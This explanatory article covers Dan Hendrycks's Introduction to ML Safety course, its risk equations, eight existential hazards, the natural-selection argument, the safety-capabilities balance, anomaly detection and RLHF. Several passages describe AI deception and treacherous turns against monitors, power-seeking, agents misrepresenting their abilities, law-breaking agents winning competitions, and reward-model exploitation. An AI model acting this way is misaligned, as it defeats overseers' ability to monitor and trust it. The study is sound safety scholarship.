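# Existential risk and the safety-capabilities balance in the Introduction to ML Safety course

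## The course and its lectures on existential risk

Introduction to ML Safety is a free online course on the safety of machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, designed and recorded it, and the center released it in 2022. Most of the lectures are about technical research, such as how to keep an image classifier accurate when someone tampers with the picture. The last lectures cover existential risk, the possibility that AI could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise.

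Hendrycks made the course for people who know some deep learning but have not necessarily accepted that AI could be an existential risk. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, most earlier teaching material assumed a reader unusually open to that idea, and the makers wanted to reach ML researchers who were not. Existential risk is therefore discussed fully only at the end, after background, hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last assignment encourages students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

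Students in a summer program, ML Safety Scholars, tried out the first version. An eight-week online run followed from February 20 to April 21, 2023. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* lists calculus and a first course in deep learning among the prerequisites. The center's *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* also advertised a run from June 12 to August 14. The programming site freeCodeCamp later released the lectures as a nine-hour video, with one part named "control" instead of "alignment". The course website was still online in March 2026 and invited people to express interest in a next semester. Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course* keeps a copy from that month.

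Hendrycks's newer teaching materials are for a wider audience. The textbook by Hendrycks (2024), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is free to read online, and Taylor & Francis sells it in print. A free Coursera course, "Introduction to AI Safety", abridges and updates the book in three modules: what AI can do today and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance.

### The hazard analysis beneath the lectures

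The vocabulary of the closing lectures comes from safety engineering, by way of Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the paper that the lectures follow. A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems meet the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it. The risk from a given hazard is then

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

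The multiplication signs in the equation mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. The equation is not meant to be calculated with actual numbers, but to show that there are several places to intervene. For example, the owner of a chemical plant can switch to less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

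Hendrycks and Mazeika relate each area of safety research to three components of risk, which are vulnerability, exposure and hazard. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research identifies hazards, such as misuse or hidden functions in a model, which lowers exposure. Alignment research makes the models themselves less hazardous, for instance by making them less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety research addresses the environment around AI systems, including cyberdefense and the quality of institutional decisions, and can lower all three.

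An engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course soon after its release found this mapping hard to follow. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer argued that exposure should mean contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring reveals hidden hazards. The engineer also did not see how robustness, understood as a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, makes the consequences of a failure less severe. The link between alignment and hazard made sense to the engineer if the hazard was a misaligned goal. The engineer also questioned the course's use of the bow tie model, a diagram with preventive barriers to the left of an accident and recovery measures to the right. The course put detection on the right, but the engineer thought it belonged on the left, because an alarm that warns of a wet floor prevents falls but does not help someone who has already fallen.

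Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, replied that anomaly detection (getting a model to flag inputs or behavior unlike its training data) could also be used to recognize situations where using an AI system would be dangerous, and to stop its use there. This would reduce exposure in the ordinary sense, but only if a person or an automatic rule acts on the alarm. Woodside also in effect concedes the point about the bow tie, because stopping a system before it does harm is prevention.

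The engineer would have preferred a simpler equation, the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences. The section *Risk Decomposition* in the successor textbook now starts with these two factors, then adds exposure, vulnerability and the ability to cope for a finer analysis.

That last term, the ability to cope, is where existential risk parts company with ordinary risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the equation by dividing by it:

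Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

A town that can rebuild after a flood faces a smaller risk than one that cannot. If people lose control of a strong AI system, however, their ability to cope may be zero, and an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is "limitlessly great". This is a reasonable way to say that such events are in a class of their own, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. By this reasoning, a one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance are both infinite risks, and the risk stays infinite after any safety measure that leaves some chance of disaster.

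The paper has another tool that can rank them. Engineers count the reliability of a system in nines, and an event with a probability of success *p* has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year. The yearly probability of avoiding it is 0.99, which is two nines, and the expected time to catastrophe is 1/0.01, or 100 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% adds a third nine and raises the expected time to 1,000 years. The chance of getting through a century rises from about 37% to about 90%.

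A fourth nine of reliability would lower the yearly risk by only another 0.09 percentage points, but it would again multiply the expected time before failure by ten, to 10,000 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore argue that work on reliability does not have steeply diminishing returns when the failure is permanent.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. This assumption may not fit AI. If most of the danger falls in a single period of transition, with a total 10% chance of catastrophe, then cutting that chance to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which is well worth having but not a tenfold gain. Nobody can measure *p* for an event that has never happened, either. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika could cite only estimates, some of them single-digit percentages for the next century. A figure of 5%, spread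 evenly over the years, comes to roughly 0.05% a year, or 3.3 nines.

Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back through a chain of events to a root cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer a systems view, largely taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which safety emerges from a whole organization and its technology. They object that looking for a root cause assumes causes are linear. In a complex system, causes form loops, several act at once, and many of the important ones are diffuse, such as a culture that treats safety as a nuisance, a safety team without computing power, operators who have learned to ignore alarms, or pressure to beat a competitor. An investigator who works backward from the failure to one broken part will miss most of these.

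On the systems view, research can contribute to safety by making safety features cheaper or improving a field's incentives, so scientists need not show that a project blocks a specific route to disaster. The drawback is that researchers can claim some indirect benefit for almost any project. The engineer's more modest complaint was that the course introduces STAMP, Leveson's framework for accidents with nonlinear causes, but, as far as the engineer could tell, never applies it.

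### Eight speculative hazards

The lecture X-Risk Overview gives broad arguments that AI may be an existential risk, and Possible Existential Hazards covers specific ways this could happen. The course makers chose to include too many failure modes rather than too few, and refer students to the 2022 paper for a fuller description. In that paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight failure modes, which they call speculative.

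*Weaponization* means using AI for destructive purposes, and it could lead to other catastrophes. By 2022, machine learning had already advanced aerial combat and the discovery of chemical weapons. Unlike a warhead, a stolen model can spread by copy and paste, so one malicious actor may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

*Enfeeblement* happens more slowly. As machines do more of the work faster and more cheaply, organizations hand over control to keep up, and people lose their skills and any reason to learn new ones.

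*Eroded epistemics* is a decline in how well a society reasons. Personalized disinformation and inflammatory arguments could leave people unable to agree on facts or make decisions together.

*Proxy misspecification* arises because AI systems need measurable objectives, which only approximate what people value. Video platforms that maximized watch time led some viewers into conspiracy theories. A much stronger system could pursue a flawed objective to a catastrophic extreme.

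*Value lock-in* could occur if data and computing power are so expensive that only a few groups control powerful AI. A regime could then use surveillance and censorship to make its own values permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this an existential risk even if nobody dies, because it would prevent better futures.

*Emergent functionality* means abilities that nobody designed or expected, some of which may be discovered only after release. New goals can also emerge. A system that breaks a long task into subgoals may pursue the subgoals at the expense of the task, much as a department can come to run a company for its own benefit.

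*Deception* can be an easier way to win approval than doing the job. Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests, and an AI system might similarly behave well only while monitored. If the system waits until it has passed inspection or can overpower its monitors, and then acts against them, safety researchers call this a treacherous turn.

*Power-seeking behavior* arises because power helps with nearly any goal. An agent with many tasks has a reason to gain and keep power, and political leaders have their own reasons to build such agents.

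The list mixes different kinds of items. Enfeeblement is a condition of society, deception is a behavior of a single model, and several items are stages of the same scenario. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) later regrouped the material under malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which sorts the dangers more by who or what causes them.

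"Speculative" also no longer describes all eight hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that organizations had already deployed models with flawed objectives. Deception has since appeared in an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. The agents used deception as a means to an end, as the 2022 paper described, but they did so in a simulated market built by the researchers, and their behavior was far from a treacherous turn.

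The engineer was most disappointed that the course's section on existential risk lacked concrete threat models. It recapped earlier topics and quoted famous people's opinions, but did not trace the steps from existing systems to a catastrophe. The most concrete example the engineer could find was weaponized AI, and they found it harder to see how deceptive or persuasive AI would lead to existential risk. In the discussion below the review, the engineer suggested that dropping the chapter might be better than leaving it in that state. Woodside answered that the section was incomplete and should be finished by the end of the fall. Another reader defended the light treatment, arguing that more material on existential risk might put off students who came only for the technical content.

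### Natural selection favors AIs over humans

One lecture in the closing section, provisionally called Risks from Human-AI Coevolution, was not yet available when the course launched. The finished course instead has a lecture named after a paper by Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It provides much of what the engineer found missing, an argument with premises and a mechanism, though it concerns populations of AI systems and the firms and states that use them.

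The argument in the lecture slides (Hendrycks, 2024) begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and variants must differ in how fast they propagate. None of these conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks applies them to anything that can be copied with changes, including ideas, car designs and computer programs.

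AI development seems to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Many developers build many models for different purposes, and groups of varied agents often do better than copies of one. Developers fine-tune old models and reuse successful designs and data, so traits persist. Users adopt some models more than others. Hendrycks adds that more competition and variation make selection stronger and the resulting danger greater.

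The second step is that selection tends to favor selfishness, which Hendrycks defines as behavior that spreads an agent's own kind at the expense of others, whatever the motive. In the 2023 paper's example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent will behave like the first most of the time, but it can also break the law when doing so would benefit its company. Over many rounds of competition, the second company does better, other firms copy its agent, and the law-abiding design disappears, even though no one wanted an AI that breaks the law.

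Hendrycks reviews the biological explanations for cooperation among animals and argues that they fail between advanced AI and people. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer, and humans may have little. Kin selection favors relatives, but AI systems share hardly any information with humans. Group selection could make AI agents loyal to one another and hostile to outsiders. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Giving each agent a good objective would not be enough, since agents that behave well individually can still produce a bad outcome together. Hendrycks looks partly to institutions, including a "Leviathan", a collective of agents that restrains the selfish ones.

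The weak point is the move from the first step to the second. Lewontin's conditions are enough for selection, but they do not determine which traits it favors. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet breeders have made many of them docile. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich press this objection in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), arguing that when intelligent planners choose which AI systems to copy, evolution resembles domestication more than life in the wild and may well favor obedience. They accept Hendrycks's warning for systems that go feral, meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness should produce sycophants, which are dangerous because they confirm people in unhealthy beliefs. Even in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which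 takes seriously the prospect of AI systems designing their successors, humans at first decide which lineages get computing power.

The results of domestication depend on the breeder's criteria, however, and an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how those can go wrong. They set up populations of twenty agents that all ran the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each round, every agent did an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In one market, wrong answers cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Their output fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

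Nobody had told the agents about prices or bankruptcy, and they got no feedback, so no agent could have been scheming. The market removed those that showed their working. In a control population with random removal, accuracy drifted upward if anything, which suggests that selection caused the collapse. However, the agents evolved to be careless rather than selfish, in a market that paid for wrong answers, and the researchers had picked a task in which accuracy was known to depend on length. The experiment supports Hendrycks's view that competition can produce traits nobody asked for, but leaves open whether those traits will include a drive for power. The bidding agents that learned to deceive don't settle this either, because they rewrote their own instructions, which is individual adaptation rather than selection in a population.

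AI altruism toward humans may also survive selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a case in which helping humans reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction but strengthens the human capacity to support AI systems. Selection can then favor a mixture of aligned and self-directed behavior, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. If the help is too poorly targeted, alignment disappears. This result is narrower than Hendrycks's claim, in his slide on reciprocity, that advanced AI has nothing to gain from dealing fairly with humans. Much depends on how long AI systems continue to need people.

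### What researchers can do in advance

The lecture on Safety-Capabilities Balance covers how research done now could affect systems that do not yet exist. In the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that one way is to start early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They also give the internet as a warning, since its early protocols made little provision for security and users still face the consequences. Researchers can also make attacks more expensive and have tested methods ready for a crisis, when governments and companies turn to whatever is available. According to the lecture, all such work should improve safety without making AI more capable in general.

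## Anomaly detection as the model case

The rule that safety research should not improve AI's general capabilities is based on the view that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent system makes fewer mistakes and can foresee more of the consequences of its actions, but it can also do more damage if people misuse it or lose control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent may be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of Hendrycks's later textbook, gives the example that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people.

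Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean abilities that help with almost any task, such as accuracy on typical problems, reasoning and planning. Many safety scores rise with these abilities. For example, pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before being adapted to a task, improves accuracy as well as several measures of robustness and monitoring. A researcher who reports a better safety score may therefore have only built a more capable model, which other people were going to build anyway.

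The paper illustrates this with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on a safety metric and is no more capable. Model C also does better than A on the safety metric, but its general capabilities are higher. When such a rise is a side effect of safety work, Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a capabilities externality. Model B is clearly an improvement on A, but Model C may or may not be safer overall, because its extra intelligence could do good or harm.

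Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method can do this while making models somewhat more capable, as long as it improves safety more than the added capability would have by default. They advise researchers who want to be more cautious to avoid capabilities externalities as far as possible. Either way, researchers have to measure both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes an indicator of general capabilities, such as a classifier's accuracy or an agent's score in Atari games.

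Hendrycks and Mazeika call an adversarial "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. They do not think capabilities are inherently bad, and they expect humanity will eventually need them to reach its full potential. They want capabilities researchers to focus on the benefits of AI and safety researchers on the worst risks, much as security specialists work alongside other software engineers. However, this division of labor restrains only the safety researchers, so the balance can still get worse if the much larger capabilities field moves fast enough, even if every safety paper improves it.

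Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on and can wait for others to build more capable systems. Others argue that a well-intentioned team should race ahead of less careful competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and even if one could, they think extra resources might do more good in safety research.

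### Image classifiers in 2022

The paper's worked example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. A classifier gives a probability to each of its categories, and the simplest detector flags a picture when the highest of these probabilities is low. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced this method in 2016. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal picture. A score of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

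Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and by their AUROC at anomaly detection. Among ordinary classifiers, more accurate models were generally also better at detecting anomalies. But if that trend continued to 100% accuracy, AUROC would reach only about 88%. A classifier that never mislabeled a familiar picture would still rate an anomaly as less anomalous than a normal picture about one time in eight. To do better, researchers need methods that improve detection beyond this trend, and the plot included some that did so without much gain in accuracy.

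The comparison comes down to a subtraction. If one point of accuracy normally brings β points of AUROC, then

Differential gain = change in AUROC − β × change in accuracy

Suppose β is 0.5. A training method that adds four points of accuracy and two of AUROC has a differential gain of zero, because it only moves the model along the line. A new detector that adds four points of AUROC and leaves the classifier unchanged has a gain of four. A method that adds four points of accuracy and five of AUROC has a gain of three. It improves the balance but fails the stricter test, because it also makes the model more capable.

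Hendrycks and Mazeika also refer to a safety-capabilities ratio, "so to speak". Dividing AUROC by accuracy would score bad models above good ones. A classifier with 30% accuracy and 60% AUROC has a ratio of 2, while one with 90% accuracy and 85% AUROC has a ratio below 1.

### Does detection still track capability?

The plot shows a result from 2022, and newer work has found a less consistent relationship. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers. All the classifiers were ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, so only the training method differed. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). Above that level, the relationship disappeared or slightly reversed (−0.08). Training methods that raise accuracy further can compress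 a model's internal features, which makes familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to tell apart.

A model can also become more capable by getting bigger, and there the old trend seems to hold. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, added detectors to pretrained models without changing the models themselves. One detector computes the average and spread of the model's internal representations of normal data, and flags inputs whose representations lie far from them. On two hard sets of unfamiliar images, its average AUROC rose from 70.7% with the smallest of three vision models to 79.7% with the middle one and 88.7% with the largest. On a test of unfamiliar requests to a digital assistant, AUROC rose from 85.6% to 90.3% as the language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

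The choice of detector also mattered less as the vision models grew. Barkley and colleagues compared the simple detector with a more elaborate one, and the gap between them on the hard images shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5. This is awkward for the 2022 argument, because designing a better detector is the kind of work that improves safety without improving capabilities. But the comparison covers only two detectors, and others may still differ. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that, for a single ImageNet classifier, average AUROC rises from 86.1% with the simplest detector to 90.3% with the best of the eight listed. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, so the whole gain is differential. On the hardest test set, however, the detector with the best average was no better than the simplest.

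A new detector thus raised the score by about four points without reducing capability, while a larger model raised it by 18. This comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but there is another reason to expect limits on what a detector can add. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate the categories it knows. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the classifier's internal features scored 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the classifier never had to learn to tell dogs from cats.

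Li and colleagues conclude that larger classifiers and more data do not remove this mismatch. The image models that Barkley and colleagues used had learned general visual features without labels, which may be why larger versions did better. In either case, a detector cannot recover information that the model never learned. Large gains in detection may therefore require better representations, which are likely to help with many other tasks too. Researchers can expect work on anomaly detection to improve the balance, but they may have to settle for smaller gains if they want to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

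### Which scores count as safety

In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the engineer who reviewed the course could not see why AUROC is mainly a safety metric while ImageNet accuracy is a capabilities metric. To the engineer, making a classifier robust to tampered images also seemed like making a better classifier. Woodside replied that robustness to attacks does not enhance capabilities, since robust models tend to be less accurate, but conceded that anomaly detection is "a bit more correlated with general capabilities".

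The experiment by Krumpl and colleagues supports Woodside's point about robustness. Most of the low-accuracy models in their collection had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand tampered inputs. Among the low-accuracy models, lower accuracy tended to go with worse anomaly detection. A method can therefore improve one safety metric and harm another, and a plot of capabilities against a single safety metric won't show this.

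The engineer was partly right about AUROC, because how far it is separate from accuracy depends on the detector. With the simplest detector, Krumpl and colleagues found an average AUROC of 90.7% when the classifier had labeled the normal pictures correctly, but only 67.7% when it had labeled them incorrectly. That detector was partly measuring whether the classifier was right. Another detector, GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases.

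The two metrics still differ in practice. Accuracy measures how often a model is right about familiar inputs, while AUROC measures how well it flags unfamiliar ones so that a person or an automatic rule can step in. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. They count accuracy as a general capability and advise safety researchers to work on the other two. The engineer doubted this as well, because a better-calibrated model makes better forecasts and is therefore more powerful.

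Names alone will not settle such disputes. The 2022 paper proposes measuring how closely a score follows general capabilities, but the result depends on which indicator of general capabilities is used. ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable choice for a classifier, but it would miss most of what matters about a language model.

### Preparing methods for future systems

Hendrycks and Mazeika also use anomaly detection to illustrate how work now could make later systems safer. Research on anomaly detection for deep learning began several years before their paper. They argue that this early start made the methods more mature than they would otherwise have been, and that adding safety features late in a system's development costs more and is sometimes impossible. The engineer wondered how well the early work would carry over to later systems, since it may be hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to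 a very general system. Woodside answered that detectors trained with one set of anomalies can also catch kinds outside that set.

Developers are more likely to include a safety feature if it takes little time and computing power. The more elaborate detector from Barkley and colleagues trains in two minutes on a single graphics processor. It adds about 5.4 milliseconds to the processing time of a language model with 4 billion parameters, and it can reject an unfamiliar request before the model starts to answer. These computing demands are hardly a reason to leave it out, though false alarms would still annoy users.

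Detectors can also make attacks harder, because an attacker has to fool the detector as well as the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect this to reduce the number and severity of attacks, but not to provide perfect protection. It works only if the detector can withstand attacks too, and ordinary AUROC tests with natural photographs do not measure that.

Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that when a crisis comes, anomaly detection could be simple and reliable enough for governments to require it. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, several leading detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard ResNet-50, which researchers had probably used to develop them, and some did much worse when the model was trained differently. A regulation that named one of these detectors could therefore be out of date as soon as developers changed how they train their models.

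Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that anomaly detectors will eventually notice when an AI system acquires a new and dangerous goal, early enough for people to respond. But a system that deceives its monitors would try to look normal, so a high AUROC on unusual photographs is weak evidence that such a detector would work.

### Differential technological development

When Hendrycks and Mazeika write of improving safety "differentially", they draw on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He thought they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for instance, they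 should promote vaccines and diagnostic tests and delay biological weapons.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. The shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Even vaccines can help an attacker who has immunized his own side. Nielsen found that some well-informed people would call a technology, such as a link between brains and computers, "obviously" defensive, while others would call the same technology "obviously" offensive.

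Bostrom's list shows how such judgments change. In 2002 he listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a technology especially worth promoting, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, though he finds it plausible that using superintelligence for protection will prove essential. He thinks the category is clear enough for things like aircraft safety, but doubts that it is useful for predicting the long-term effects of new technologies. He recommends repeated evaluation by independent people.

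The test in the 2022 paper avoids some of this difficulty by replacing a forecast with two measurements. A researcher can check now whether a detector raises AUROC and leaves accuracy unchanged, but cannot tell from those results how people will use it. A government could use it to pick out unusual behavior among its citizens, and a company could use it to make a risky product reliable enough to sell.

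### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, rejects the idea that research is good on balance whenever it helps alignment more than capabilities, because some research has to happen in sequence and extra people cannot make up for lost years. In *A note about differential technological development*, he supposes that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

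Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the slow pieces of alignment need 25 years. If a research program completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer, alignment fails because the slow pieces have only 24 years. It fails even though the program has done 90% of the alignment work and used up only 8% of the time.

If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, the slow work could not have finished anyway. If AGI is instead equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 60 years from now, the slow work has a 70% chance of finishing in time, and bringing every date forward by two years lowers this to 66%. If the program guarantees that the parallel work will be ready, the trade is worthwhile as long as that work would otherwise have had less than about a 94% chance of being ready. Soares thinks the parallel work is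 not the bottleneck, so someone who agrees with him should refuse the trade.

Readers disputed this. One pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among many people than mathematics, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. A defender of Soares's view answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought that practical methods, without a complete theory, might be enough to align roughly human-level AI, which could then help align its successors. That would shorten the slow part, as long as developers did not build stronger systems than they could align.

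It also matters which part of capabilities research a project speeds up. If building AGI also involves slow steps that must be done in sequence, a safety project that helps only with the parallel steps may not bring AGI closer. The reader who raised this suspected that Soares would expect few sequential steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives some reason to expect them, since it disputes the common assumption that AI research can use any number of workers at once, even when the workers are machines.

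Soares's objection applies to the requirement that research improve the balance, because a project can meet that requirement and still use up time. It applies much less to the stricter requirement that research avoid capabilities externalities. One reader doubted that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs would affect when AGI arrives at all, because they thought progress depends mostly on making models larger. This seems right for a detector added to a finished model, but not for work that improves detection by building better representations.

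## Learning from human preferences as the disputed case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model by training it toward outputs that people prefer, whereas an anomaly detector can run alongside a finished model without changing it. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. Hendrycks suspects that much of this work is capabilities research under another name. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, considers it a necessary first step toward aligning AI.

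### How RLHF works

People first compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives every output a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an output that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The language model then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

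The reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how John Schulman and colleagues studied this. They used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of a human, and trained a second, less accurate reward model on its judgments. They then trained a language model to score well on the second reward model and scored its outputs with the first as well. As training continued, the two scores diverged.

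### Preferences about what?

Hendrycks's main objection would apply even to a perfect reward model. People prefer a programming answer that works to one that crashes, but a record of that preference does not separate competence from good character. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers of search engines, advertising and machine translation also use human feedback. Researchers who train language models on preferences about summaries, answers and code, and call these preferences "human values", may mostly be making the models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

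In the 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that preferences of this kind can easily encode a company's goals, and disparagingly called the result "business alignment". He accepted that this is alignment of a sort, but doubted that it gives a system ethics. He preferred to speak of intent alignment, meaning that the model is itself disposed to do what people want.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose in the 2022 paper to model values that do not depend on the task. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and what philosophers call normative factors, such as a parent's special obligations to a child. They suggest that an AI system could weigh these values in a "moral parliament", in which sub-agents represent different ethical views and ask people for help when unsure.

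An early attempt is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues labeled actions as morally good or bad. An agent earns points for progress in the game, and researchers can separately count how often it does something wrong. The team also built an "artificial conscience" that reduced immoral behavior. Hendrycks reported that in a later set of games, a penalty for acquiring power made agents less powerful without lowering their reward. But behaving ethically often did lower reward, so he expected researchers to improve the trade-off rather than eliminate it.

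Modeling values shares some of RLHF's problems. A model of human values is still a proxy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that a strong optimizer could exploit its flaws too. They also want advanced systems to forecast an action's long-term effects on people's well-being better than humans can, an ability that would help with many other tasks. In his talk, Hendrycks acknowledged that language models' knowledge of common-sense morality, which came from general progress, had already been very useful for safety.

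### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Truthfulness raises the same difficulty as preferences, because it sounds like a safety goal but one of its three parts, accuracy, is a general capability. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct and honest if it asserts only what it believes. The third part is calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the statements made with 70% confidence are true.

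A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it says "Canberra" only because it expects the user to like that answer, the statement is true but the model is being dishonest. More knowledge would correct the mistake but would not make the model more honest.

Hendrycks told his audience that researchers could rebrand much ordinary work as safety by calling accuracy "truthfulness". Researchers studying honesty would instead, for example, identify what a model represents as true and compare it with the model's output. A later benchmark, MASK, measures honesty separately from accuracy.

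One objection is that honesty also has commercial value. Companies hesitate to release systems that confidently make false statements, so a method that prevents this could speed up the adoption of AI. Hendrycks's side answers that making a product more valuable is different from making it more intelligent, because a safer system is easier to sell even if its reasoning and planning have not improved. By this argument, honesty research still counts as safety research, but the case against RLHF is also weaker to the extent that RLHF mainly makes models easier to use.

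### RLHF on the X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika end their paper with the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can fill in for their own work. Items 1 to 8 cover the work's long-term effects on advanced AI, items 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and item 15 leaves room for doubts and clarifications. The paper includes five completed examples, but none is about RLHF. The answers below, for RLHF applied to a general-purpose assistant, are therefore only an illustration.

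| Question | Illustrative answer for RLHF |
|---|---|
| 9. How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | It directs existing abilities toward what users ask for and away from harmful answers. Whether the safety gain is larger has to be measured. |
| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | It makes AI more useful, which attracts investment. It may also teach models to please people at the expense of honesty. |
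| 11. Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | Yes, including summarization, question answering and programming. |
| 12. Does it improve general goals, such as reasoning or planning? | Yes. The list of goals includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". |
| 13. Does general cognitive ability predict the skill in people? | Partly. It predicts good programming better than it predicts courtesy. |
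| 14. Does it advance safety along with other capabilities? | Yes. |

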